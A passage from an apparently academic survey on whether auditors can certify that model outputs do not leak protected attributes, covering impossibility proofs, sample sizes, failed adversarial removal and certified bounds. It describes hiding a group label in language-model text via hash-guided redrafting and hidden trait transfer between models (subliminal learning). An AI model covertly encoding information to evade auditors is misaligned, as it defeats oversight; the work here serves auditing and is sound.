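In the codebook world, a fixed codebook lists one group for every possible output, and each person belongs to the group listed for theirs. Fair coin tosses filled in the codebook once, before the audit. Anyone who holds it can read a person's group from the output, so the leakage is 1 bit. (A random codebook does not split the outputs exactly in half, but with so many entries the shortfall is far below 10^−30 bits.)

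The auditor sees the outputs and groups of a million people, but not the codebook. The data would look the same if the coin for each codebook entry were tossed only when that output first appeared. Each person would then get a new toss, as in the coin world, unless their output had already appeared, in which case the codebook would put them in the same group as the earlier person. A million people form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and each pair shares an output with probability 2^−128, so the chance of any repeat is about 10^−27.

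The negative result follows in four steps:

1. Take any method that computes an upper limit from a sample and is valid with 95% confidence, whatever the true distribution.
2. In the codebook world the leakage is 1 bit, so the method has to return about 1 bit or more in at least 95% of samples.
3. Samples without repeats have the same distribution in the coin world.
4. The method therefore returns about 1 bit or more in at least 95% of samples from the coin world too, give or take the 10^−27 chance of a repeat.

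The model in the coin world leaks nothing, but the upper limit on its leakage is no better than 1 bit, which holds for any binary attribute without any data. McAllester and Stratos used similar reasoning to prove a ceiling on lower bounds, but the same idea applied to upper limits gives an auditor nothing tighter than that 1 bit.

The same argument applies to a model that leaks a little. If 60% of the people with a certain output belong to group 1, a coin flip with a 60% chance of group 1 can set the codebook entry for that output. Samples from the two models look the same if no output repeats, but the codebook model's outputs reveal the attribute completely to anyone with the codebook. An auditor may have a valid lower bound of 0.01 bits on the leakage, but the upper bound is still the attribute's full entropy.

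Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a closely related result about confidence intervals for the probability of a binary label. In an audit, the label is the attribute, and the probability is a person's chance of being in group 1 given the model's output for them. If this chance is 50% for every output, a 95% interval that is valid for all distributions must have an average length of at least 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. The theorem covers continuous outputs, for which no single value has positive probability, at any sample size.

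Some other impossibility results rely on rare events, which matter less here. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) constructs a pair of variables that are independent except on rare occasions, when one nearly copies the other and conveys an enormous number of bits. *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs* (Boreale, 2014) compares a program that always returns 0 with one that returns 1 only for input 42. With a balanced binary attribute, however, outputs with a total probability of ε can add at most ε bits to the leakage. If a kind of output never appears among a million people, its probability is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, so it can add at most about 0.000003 bits. The codebook is a much more serious problem because its leakage is in ordinary outputs that the auditor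 has seen.

### How many people an audit would need

Only repeated outputs can distinguish the coin world from the codebook world. When two people share an output, their groups match half the time in the coin world and always in the codebook world, so ten repeats would usually be enough to tell the two apart. But with 2^128 possible outputs, an auditor would need about 2 × 10^19 records for a 50% chance of seeing even one repeat.

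Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, prove a general threshold at n², where n is the sample size. If the effective support size, the smallest number of values that cover most of the probability, is far above n², outputs repeat too rarely for any assumption-free interval for the group probability to be informative. Informative intervals become possible when it is far below n², even if the sample contains only a small fraction of the possible outputs.

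For a sample of a million people, the threshold is around 10^12 outputs. Suppose a model has 10^8 equally likely outputs. The sample would then contain about 5,000 pairs of people with the same output. If half of these pairs are from the same group, the 95% upper limit on the true same-group rate, r, is about 51.2%. For a balanced attribute, the leakage in bits is at most 2r − 1, which gives an upper limit of 0.023 bits.

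Lee and Barber show that their limit stays the same even if the auditor knows the distribution of outputs exactly, because the uncertainty is about which group goes with which output. Running the model many more times without recording the attribute therefore does not help, since those runs only give information about the distribution of outputs.

Outputs in practice are not equally likely, which makes the problem harder. Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, determined how many samples it takes to tell independence from a dependence of at least a given size. For a binary attribute and k possible outputs, the number is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

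√(2k)/ε² and 2^(1/3) k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3)

ε is the total variation distance between the true joint distribution and the nearest one in which attribute and output are independent. For a balanced binary attribute, it is roughly half the largest parity gap. A valid upper limit on leakage that was usually small for models that leak nothing could serve as a test of independence, so a certificate needs data from at least as many people as such a test does.

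The table applies the formula to a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), for an auditor who wants to rule out a parity gap of 0.1.

| Length of output | Possible outputs | People needed, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^5 | 200,000 |
| 2 tokens | 10^10 | 300 million |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 700 billion |
| 10 tokens | 10^50 | 10^35 |

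The exponent of 2/3 is higher than the 1/2 that repeats alone would suggest. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens, 2026) explains that in the hardest cases, most of the probability falls on common outputs that carry no evidence, while the dependence lies among many rare ones. Most repeats then involve common outputs and don't help the auditor detect dependence.

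Aliakbarpour and colleagues also ask how much a prediction of the joint distribution, such as one based on historical data, would help. An accurate prediction shrinks the k^(2/3) term, but the √(2k)/ε² term remains because the test still has to be valid if the prediction is wrong. For ten tokens, the test would need about 6 × 10^27 people even with a perfect prediction.

### A non-significant test is not evidence of independence

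A shuffling test of independence with a 5% false-alarm rate gives a non-significant result 95% of the time in the coin world. It does the same in the codebook world, because the data have the same distribution. A non-significant result therefore should not change anyone's odds between no leakage and complete leakage.

Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, show that for continuous outputs and any valid test, there is a dependence of a given size that the test detects barely more often than it raises false alarms. A test designed for that dependence would find it with a moderate sample, but the auditor would have to know which dependence to look for.

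A non-significant result does count against leaks that the test would probably have detected. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates, the best possible test has a 95% chance of detecting a shift in the average output with a sample of about 8,000 people. A non-significant result is then 19 times as likely without the shift as with it. This is evidence against a leak of that size and form, but not against a codebook.

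### Fairness notions that condition on a continuous outcome

To check separation, an auditor has to compare people with the same true outcome. If the outcome is whether a borrower defaulted, the auditor can run an ordinary independence test within each of the two groups. If the outcome is the exact proportion of the loan that the borrower repaid, hardly any two people have the same value, so the auditor has no group to test.

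*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that conditioning on a continuous variable makes the problem much harder than ordinary independence testing. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution with a continuous conditioning variable, then its chance of detecting any given violation is also at most 5%, at every sample size. This holds even if the attribute and the output are both binary, since only the conditioning variable has to be continuous.

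A valid test of ordinary independence can detect many leaks but not all of them. A valid test of conditional independence has no power against any violation, so without further assumptions an auditor can't prove that a model violates separation, let alone that it satisfies it.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two look strongly dependent on each other and the third looks irrelevant, yet it accounts for their whole relationship. A test that reported a violation of conditional independence for all data that looked like this would raise a false alarm here.

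Shah and Peters show that some distributions that violate the condition are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every distribution that satisfies it. However, a random choice among many compliant distributions can imitate a violation, just as a random choice among codebooks imitates a fair coin.

He and colleagues doubt that such constructions explain why these tests fail in practice. They trace the false alarms of a popular family of tests to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the conditioning variable. If the auditor knows those relationships exactly, a valid test with real power exists. The auditor could know them by writing the test applications and assigning the attribute by a known rule, but not when using records of real borrowers. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reports that all the methods it benchmarks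 control false alarms when given the true conditional distribution, but that several lose that control, or most of their power, when they must estimate it.

Dividing the repaid proportion into bands makes testing possible but changes the condition being tested. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) gives a test for the case where all three variables are discrete. If each has n values, detecting a large violation takes on the order of n^(7/4) samples. But people within a band still differ in how much they repaid. If one group tends to repay slightly more and the score reflects this, the test will find dependence within the band even though the model satisfies separation exactly.

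### Real models are not random functions

One objection is that no ordinary training process produces a random codebook. Neural networks usually give similar outputs to similar people, so an estimator can learn about unseen outputs from nearby ones it has seen. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) measured how much this helps in *F-BLEAU*. They used two methods to estimate the best possible attacker's error rate on simulated systems. One counted how often each secret produced each output, and the other predicted the secret from the nearest sampled output.

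| System | Possible outputs | Examples needed by counting | Examples needed by nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby outputs tend to share a secret | 10,000 | 35,016 | 333 |
| Random relationship | 100 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| Designed to mislead nearest neighbours | 10,000 | 22,908 | 29,863 |

When the system had the right structure, nearest neighbours needed about a hundredth as many examples as counting. It did no better than counting on the random system and worse on the misleading one. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that no estimator can guarantee accuracy on every system from a finite sample. Averaged over all possible systems, every learning method, including random guessing, has the same expected error on outputs it has not seen.

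A developer who wanted to hide an attribute in letters written by a language model could build something close to a codebook. The model could redraft each letter until the last bit of a secret hash of the text (a scrambled number computed from it) matched the applicant's group, which would take two drafts on average. An auditor who trusts the developer might reasonably consider a codebook too unlikely to worry about, but a certificate is most useful when the auditor cannot rely on trust.

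Leakage of this kind can also arise by accident. If every letter includes a case number, each letter identifies the applicant and therefore the applicant's group, but a sample of letters with different case numbers may show no pattern. Only someone with the register linking case numbers to applicants can use this information, but information counts towards mutual information even when no feasible decoder can read it.

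One could also reply that real outputs vary far less than their length suggests. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this variety with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps at each point in a text. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), alignment tuning, the further training that turns a base language model into an assistant, sharply concentrates probability on fewer continuations.

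Small differences in the branching factor greatly change how often texts repeat. Over 100 tokens, a factor of 1.2 would give about 80 million plausible texts, so a million letters would contain thousands of repeats. A factor of 1.5 would give 4 × 10^17 texts and almost certainly no repeats. The branching factor also describes replies to a single prompt, whereas an audit pools letters about many people, which adds variety.

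The auditor can check this claim by counting repeats, unlike the claim that a model contains no codebook. But if outputs outside the well-covered set make up 5% of the total, they can still hide up to 0.05 bits about a balanced binary attribute. Only a small, finite set of outputs removes the problem completely. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives intervals for that case that need no assumptions about the distribution.

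### Smoothness and low latent dimension

A more precise version of the reply assumes that a person's chance of being in group 1 changes only gradually as the output changes. This rules out a codebook that jumps between neighbouring outputs, so an auditor can average over people with similar outputs. Barber reviews the standard result that, for an output of d numbers, the error in the estimated chance shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β describes the degree of smoothness. β = 1 means that the slope has a known limit, and β = 2 means that the slope also changes gradually.

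The next table uses this rate to estimate how many people are needed to reduce the error to 0.1. When the true chance is 50%, an error of that size still allows a leak of 0.029 bits.

| Dimensions of the output | People needed if β = 1 | People needed if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^7 |
| 100 | 10^102 | 10^52 |

Smoothness therefore makes a certificate practical for an output of one or two numbers but not for a long vector. Pichler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for entropy and mutual information. They derive an explicit confidence bound for densities with a known maximum slope and a known, bounded range. Their method divides each coordinate into bins, and the sample has to be much larger than the resulting number of cells. With ten coordinates, their theorem needs at least 21 bins per coordinate even for the smoothest possible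 density, or about 17 trillion cells. They describe the theorem as a proof of concept.

The auditor also has to justify the assumption, and cannot do so from the audit data. In the coin world, the chance of being in group 1 is 50% for every output, so it varies smoothly. In the codebook world, it jumps between 0% and 100%. The samples look the same in both worlds, so no test on them can confirm that the chance varies smoothly. Pichler and colleagues write that such regularity conditions "are not subject to empirical test".

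The auditor also cannot use the data to choose the degree of smoothness. Barber cites a result that a confidence interval for the chance at a given output cannot both remain valid for rough functions and be as short as possible whenever the true function is smoother. The auditor therefore has to fix β and the maximum slope in advance. If the true slope is steeper, the certificate may be wrong, and its 95% confidence level does not account for that risk.

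A low latent dimension would help by reducing d. If everything a 100-coordinate vector reveals about the attribute passes through two known combinations of its coordinates, the number of people in the table falls from 10^102 to 10,000 with β = 1. But this assumes that the attribute is independent of the rest of the vector given those two combinations. That is conditional independence given continuous variables, so by Shah and Peters's theorem no valid test has any power to detect that it is false. The auditor can show that the outputs vary in only a few directions, but this does not show how the attribute depends on position along those directions.

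Without smoothness, even low-dimensional outputs can hide leakage. A single score stored as a 64-bit number can take about 2 × 10^19 values. If all of them are equally likely, the probability that a million scores contain a repeat is only about 3 in 100 million, so the final digits could reveal everyone's group and the sample would contain no evidence of it. If the model's owner rounds the score to a few values or adds a known amount of noise before releasing it, the rounding or noise limits what those digits can reveal, and the auditor does not have to assume a limit.

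## Attributes recovered after a trained adversary found nothing

Leakage can go undetected even without a codebook or a dishonest developer. In experiments on text and on faces, researchers trained networks to remove a protected attribute. A detector's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier then recovered the attribute.

### An adversary at 49% and an attacker at 56%

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind on tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, which two small networks took as input. One performed the main task, such as predicting whether the tweet was positive or negative, and the other, the adversary, predicted the author's race. Each training step adjusted the adversary to predict race better and the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse.

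The data contained equal numbers from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets, but it was right 56.0% of the time. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it scored 59.7%.

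They repeated the experiment with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and with gender and age as protected attributes. The adversary's accuracy ended at around 50% in every case. The last two columns below are calculated from the attacker's accuracy, ignoring sampling error. The first shows the parity gap of a rule that follows the attacker's guesses, and the second shows the smallest leakage consistent with that accuracy.

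| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no removal | Attacker, after adversarial training | Parity gap | Minimum leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.050 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 | 0.021 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 | 0.015 |

With about 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is roughly half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the race results. The gender and age data come from only 436 people, so those figures are less certain. The race labels are predictions based on each author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case, because the language in such data strongly predicts the label.

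One possible explanation was that the encoder had overfit and hid race only in the tweets it was trained on. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers' accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%.

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Training with five at once lowered the attacker's accuracy at recovering race on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Larger adversaries sometimes made race easier to recover. When the training data linked race to sentiment, the attacker reached 60.6% accuracy on the encoder trained with the standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% on those trained with larger ones.

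### Why a fresh attacker does better

The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, so the expressiveness gap cannot explain why the attacker recovered attributes that the adversary missed. The adversary could have matched the attacker with different weights, but training did not find them, so the difference is an optimisation gap.

The adversary has a harder job because the encoder keeps changing. Suppose the output is a single number, +1 for everyone in group 1 and −1 for everyone in group 0. Once the adversary learns that positive means group 1, the encoder can defeat it by reversing the signs. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the encoder reverses the signs again. The adversary's accuracy could average 50% over many rounds, although the number reveals everyone's group throughout. An attacker trained on the frozen encoder would learn the rule at once.

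In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by also training the adversary on outputs stored from earlier steps. They work with face recognition templates, the vectors a system stores to recognise people. In one variant of their method, the adversary predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, while a separately trained attacker reached at least 62.2%. Part of that gap may be because the variant's adversary received a noisy version of the vector, while the attacker received the vector without the noise.

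A newly trained classifier can also miss an attribute that is present, sometimes for trivial reasons. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) examined vectors from several adversarial methods and found some on which a classifier could not predict the attribute. After they rescaled each coordinate to have the same mean and spread, a classifier no more complex than the first predicted it very easily. Rescaling leaves mutual information unchanged, but a network may take very long to learn from a coordinate that varies only a thousandth as much as the others. Öztürk and colleagues had a similar failure when they trained a deep network without rescaling the inputs or weighting the two classes to balance them, and it assigned every face to the majority class.

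### Recovery after newer removal methods

Some methods remove an attribute with a mathematical guarantee, but only against linear classifiers. One of them, LEACE, computes the smallest change to the vectors that makes the attribute unpredictable for any linear classifier. Öztürk and colleagues tested it on gender:

| Attacker | Accuracy before LEACE | Accuracy after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.1% | 48.0% |
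| Neural network | 95.8% | 96.0% |

Gender remained almost completely readable even though the guarantee held. Other methods do not stop even linear classifiers. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests a method that replaces the 100 coordinates of an image vector most closely tied to an attribute. After the replacement, logistic regression lost less than 1% of its accuracy at predicting race, gender and age. For voice recordings, *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) finds that nonlinear classifiers consistently detect leakage that linear ones miss, especially about age.

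*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested nonlinear removal on vectors from the language model BERT, using tweets from the same collection as Elazar and Goldberg's race experiments. Each result is the highest accuracy among several nonlinear attackers. When BERT was fine-tuned on the main task, the attackers' accuracy at predicting race after the best earlier removal method was still 12 points above chance on the mention task and 13 on the sentiment task. On biographies labelled by profession, their accuracy at predicting gender after the same method was 14 points above chance.

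Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, brought the attackers close to chance. It minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares how similar people's outputs are with how similar their attributes are. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC computed on the true distribution is zero only if the outputs and the attribute are independent. But to detect dependence from a finite sample, Akbari and colleagues assume that the dependence has a smooth structure, which the dependence created by a codebook lacks.

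Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that earlier nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether an attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover". They prove that their approach removes only the attribute if the output is exactly independent of the attribute and the original vector can be rebuilt perfectly from the output and the attribute together. They state that these conditions may not be met when training on finite data. The independence that an auditor would want to verify is therefore an assumption of the theorem.

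Leakage can be nearly complete even when attackers perform at chance level. In TEMPER's best result, gender attackers scored at most 52.5%, while the templates still matched 82.4% of same-person image pairs with few false matches. Öztürk and colleagues prove that if a template identifies a person with certainty, it also determines that person's gender, so the leakage equals the attribute's full entropy. Their attackers had to classify people they had not seen before, but someone who already holds a labelled template of the same person can find the match and read off the label.

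A different obstacle arises when the attribute closely predicts the outcome that the model should predict. Write T for that outcome. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove that

I(Y;T) ≤ I(A;Y) + H(T|A)

If the attribute determines the outcome, the last term is zero, and an output that leaks nothing about the attribute is useless for the task. Li and colleagues created this situation by training networks to recognise blond hair from photographs in which every woman was blond and no man was. Six removal methods left MINE's estimate of leakage about sex at 0.55 to 0.57 nats, compared with 0.57 without removal. MINE, a lower-bound estimator, was useful here because the leakage was large enough to detect.

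Text can also reveal attributes after explicit statements of them are removed. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which users described their own demographics, then asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each person's attributes from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, well above those of simple baselines. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its predictions that are correct.

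Users wrote these messages, so the study measures leakage from their text, not from a model's output. It also shows that an average can hide differences between groups. Llama misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella trace these errors to stereotypes, such as treating technical topics as male. An attacker trained on labelled histories from these countries might do better, so the scores are not an upper limit on what the text reveals.

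### How a limit on information covers every classifier

However many attackers an auditor tries, a later user may train a different one. An upper limit on mutual information covers that user too, as Fano's inequality shows for groups of equal size. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues prove a version for a binary attribute with groups of any size. If any decision rule applied to the output has parity gap Δ, then

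I(A;Y) ≥ g(π, Δ)

where π is the share of people in group 1 and g rises strictly with Δ from a value of zero. An upper limit on the information therefore limits Δ for every possible rule. The proof takes five steps:

1. Let V be the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities. No decision rule can have a parity gap larger than V.
2. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of each group's output distribution from the whole population's, weighted by group size.
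3. Measured in the same way as V, group 0 differs from the population by πV and group 1 by (1 − π)V.
4. A known inequality says that a KL divergence is at least f(v) when two distributions differ by v. The function f is increasing and is close to v²/2 nats for small v.
5. Together these give I(A;Y) ≥ (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ), which is the function g.

The first step is looser than necessary. V is twice the total variation distance, and that distance already bounds every parity gap, so 2Δ can replace Δ in the last line. For equal groups and a limit of 0.01 bits, the published version guarantees a gap of at most 0.24. The tighter version guarantees at most 0.12, which also follows from Fano's inequality.

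The theorem guarantees less when the groups differ in size. If one group makes up 1% of the population, a limit of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the gap is below about 0.57, even in the tighter version of the theorem. The published version gives no useful bound on the gap in this case.

### The limited quantity is itself an approximation

Nobody can compute I(A;Y) for a neural network's outputs, so the theorem needs an upper limit from somewhere else. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues criticise adversarial training because it minimises a lower bound, which may be far below the true leakage. Their own method starts from an identity. If X is the model's input, and the output depends on the attribute only through X, then

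I(A;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|A)

Their encoder adds Gaussian noise of a known size to its output, so they can calculate an upper bound on the first term. For the second term, they get a lower bound from a version of InfoNCE that compares people within the same group. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives a valid upper bound on the leakage, provided the expectations are exact.

A small leakage is hard to bound because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose the output carries 5 nats of information about the input and 4.99 nats once the attribute is known, so it leaks 0.01 nats about the attribute. If InfoNCE recovers only 4 of the 4.99 nats, the upper bound on the leakage is at least 1 nat, which is more than the entropy of any binary attribute.

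In their main experiments, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues also doubled the second term because this worked better in practice. In the example, the result would be 5 − 8 = −3 nats, which cannot be an upper bound on mutual information because mutual information is never negative. The parity theorem remains correct, but minimising this quantity does not establish the limit the theorem requires. The parity gaps they report for the trained models come from particular classifiers, and another classifier could have a larger gap. FARE avoids the problem by restricting which outputs the encoder can produce.

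### Usable information

Another response is to measure only what a realistic observer could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this quantity for a chosen class of decoders, written 𝒱. Each decoder turns an output into probabilities for the attribute, and it can also ignore the output and give fixed probabilities. The usable information, or V-information, is

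I_𝒱(Y → A) = H_𝒱(A) − H_𝒱(A|Y)

H_𝒱(A|Y) is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the class can achieve when it sees the output, and H_𝒱(A) is the lowest without seeing it. If the class contains every possible function, the difference H_𝒱(A) − H_𝒱(A|Y) is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class that can still predict the correct group shares, the difference is the classifier bound with the best decoder in that class. The expressiveness gap is the information that the class misses.

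In the lender's XOR example, the usable information for logistic regression is 0 bits. Adding the product of the two decisions as a third number raises it to 1 bit, although an unrestricted observer learns nothing new from the product. Processing an output can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to it.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. Suppose every letter from the lender includes a serial number and one encrypted digit that records the applicant's group, and the lender always uses the same secret key. The key fixes which group each combination of serial number and digit stands for, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Someone without the key could in principle try every key against letters from applicants whose groups are known, but with a 128-bit key and a trillion attempts per second, that would take about 10^19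 years. If the cipher is sound, no feasible decoder without the key does noticeably better than guessing, so the usable information for such decoders is close to zero.

An auditor might reasonably prefer the second number, because a lender cannot discriminate using a digit it cannot read, and a certificate that had to rule out every unreadable pattern would fail almost every model with long outputs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also describes a pointwise version, which measures how much an output helps a decoder predict one person's attribute. This value can be negative when the output misleads the decoder, and it could help an auditor find the few people whose attribute an output discloses.

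Usable information also has the upper limit that mutual information lacks. Suppose that every decoder's log-probabilities lie between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the value computed from N people differs from the true one by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random noise, and it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Xu and colleagues work out a case with linear decoders where the limit depends on the size of the inputs and weights but not on the number of coordinates. A vector with a thousand coordinates therefore does not by itself require a very large sample.

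The guarantee still requires a very large sample to reach the precision an audit needs. If decoders may give probabilities from 1% to 99%, B is 4.6, and the second term at 95% confidence is about 25/√N nats. Reducing that term alone to 0.01 bits requires a sample of about 13 million people. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best decoder for the sample. Training can do this for logistic regression, because the loss has no false minima, but it may not for a deep network, and the calculated upper limit could then be too low.

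### The auditor has to guess the decoder class

A limit on usable information applies only to the chosen class of decoders. In the LEACE result, an audit restricted to linear decoders would have passed face templates from which a neural network predicted gender with 96% accuracy. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes an adversarial method as effectively removing age and sex from vectors computed from CT scans, but it tested for them with linear models, so its evidence covers only linear decoders.

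Even a simple decision rule can fall outside the class of decoders. Suppose a credit score is −1 or +1 with equal probability in one group, and −2 or +2 with equal probability in the other. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression predicts the group no better with the score than without it, and the score's usable information is zero. A lender that approves every score above 1.5 would still approve half of the second group and nobody in the first. Usable information can limit a decision rule's parity gap only if the class includes decoders that predict the attribute from that rule's decisions.

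Cryptographers also restrict the observer, as Xu and colleagues point out, but they consider all attacks feasible with a given amount of computation and design the cipher around a problem they believe is hard. No comparable argument shows that an attribute is hard to read from the output of a network trained for some other purpose. The class of attackers can also become outdated. The attackers of 2018 were networks with a single hidden layer, while a 2026 auditor would have to consider language models that bring outside knowledge to a text. Anyone who stored the old outputs could apply the new decoders to them.

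### A trait that passed through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to display some trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then produces unrelated data that never mention the trait, such as continuations of number sequences. A second model, the student, trains on these numbers and sometimes picks up the trait, so that it names the cat as its favourite animal.

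The trait belonged to a model, so the experiment does not show that a model's outputs disclose a person's sex, race or age in this way. Every sequence also came from a teacher with the same trait, so the student could accumulate weak evidence over the whole training set. But a protected attribute varies from person to person, and a decoder has to infer it from the outputs about that one person.

The case matters to auditors because they would have found nothing by inspecting the data. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes the signals as invisible to normal filtering and inspection, and quotes Cloud as saying, "We don't know exactly how it works." Further training of a related model revealed the signal. In Nature Asia's example, the teacher and student are both GPT-4.1. The student acts as a decoder, which an auditor who tried human readers and ordinary classifiers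 would have missed.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* has since questioned how general the effect is. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, an auditor would have to specify a decoder's training method as well as its starting model.

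## Upper bounds for restricted or noisy outputs

An auditor can issue a certificate that covers every decoder if the model's owner limits outputs to a small set of values or adds random noise of a known size. Without such restrictions, samples cannot rule out leakage in outputs that almost never repeat. When there are only a few possible values, the auditor sees each one often enough to count how many people from each group receive it. Adding enough noise prevents any decoder from reading fine details that could encode a protected attribute.

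### Sorting people into a few cells

The encoder in FARE, by Jovanović and colleagues, uses a decision tree to sort people into k cells, with splits such as whether a person is older than 24. It releases only a vector that is the same for everyone in a cell. This vector holds the median or most common value of each input feature among the cell's training examples. It can have many coordinates, but it takes only k different values.

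The tree's splits should separate people by outcome while keeping the protected groups mixed. Training minimises

(1 − γ) G_outcome + γ (0.5 − G_attribute)

where G is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p) for a share p. It is 0 in a cell with only one kind of person and 0.5 in an evenly mixed one. The setting γ determines how much weight fairness gets. The certificate doesn't rely on the tree having mixed the groups well, and the same procedure works for any fixed way of assigning people to cells.

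With a finite number of cells, the balanced accuracy of the best possible attacker is a simple sum:

Σ p(y) × max( P(A=0|y) / 2P(A=0), P(A=1|y) / 2P(A=1) )

The auditor puts an upper limit on this sum in four steps:

1. **Group shares.** A Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, gives lower limits on P(A=0) and P(A=1). The auditor can use the training data here, because the tree has no effect on the size of the groups.
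2. **Cells.** On new people, the auditor computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the group shares within each cell. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each of the k intervals gets 1/k of the allowed error. Combined with step 1, this gives a limit t on the attacker's balanced accuracy in each cell.
3. **Average.** The auditor does not know exactly how common each cell is, so they average t over a third set of n people. To allow for sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of (t_max − t_min) √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)), where ε is the error allowed for this step.
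4. **Parity gap.** If the result of step 3 is S, no classifier that uses only the cell can have a parity gap above 2S − 1.

The errors allowed in the first three steps add up to 5%, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Suppose the lender's scores are low, medium and high, each of the three datasets has 10,000 people, and the sample frequencies happen to match the true ones. The auditor allows errors of 1%, 3% and 1%. In the low and high cells, the larger group's share is 60% but could be as high as 62.5%. In the medium cell, a group's share is 50% but could be as high as 51.8%. After the corrections for group shares and averaging, S is 0.589 and the certified limit on the parity gap is 0.18, while the true maximum is 0.10. The limit would be 0.15 if the auditor knew the group shares exactly.

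On a health dataset with age as the protected attribute, Jovanović and colleagues trained a small neural network on FARE's outputs. The network was 79.3% accurate, with a measured parity gap of 26.2% and a certified limit of 39.1%. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same outputs, half of them to discriminate as much as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first network, but all stayed below 39.1%. Part of the difference between 26.2% and 39.1% therefore covers classifiers with larger gaps than the first network, so sampling error doesn't account for all of it.

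A limit of 39.1% is far from zero leakage, since it allows an attacker to reach a balanced accuracy of almost 70%. Much smaller gaps are possible with fewer cells. On income data from across the United States, six cells gave a measured gap of 0.005 between the sexes and an accuracy of 75.1%. One of these cells contained all university graduates aged 25 or older who worked in management, business or science.

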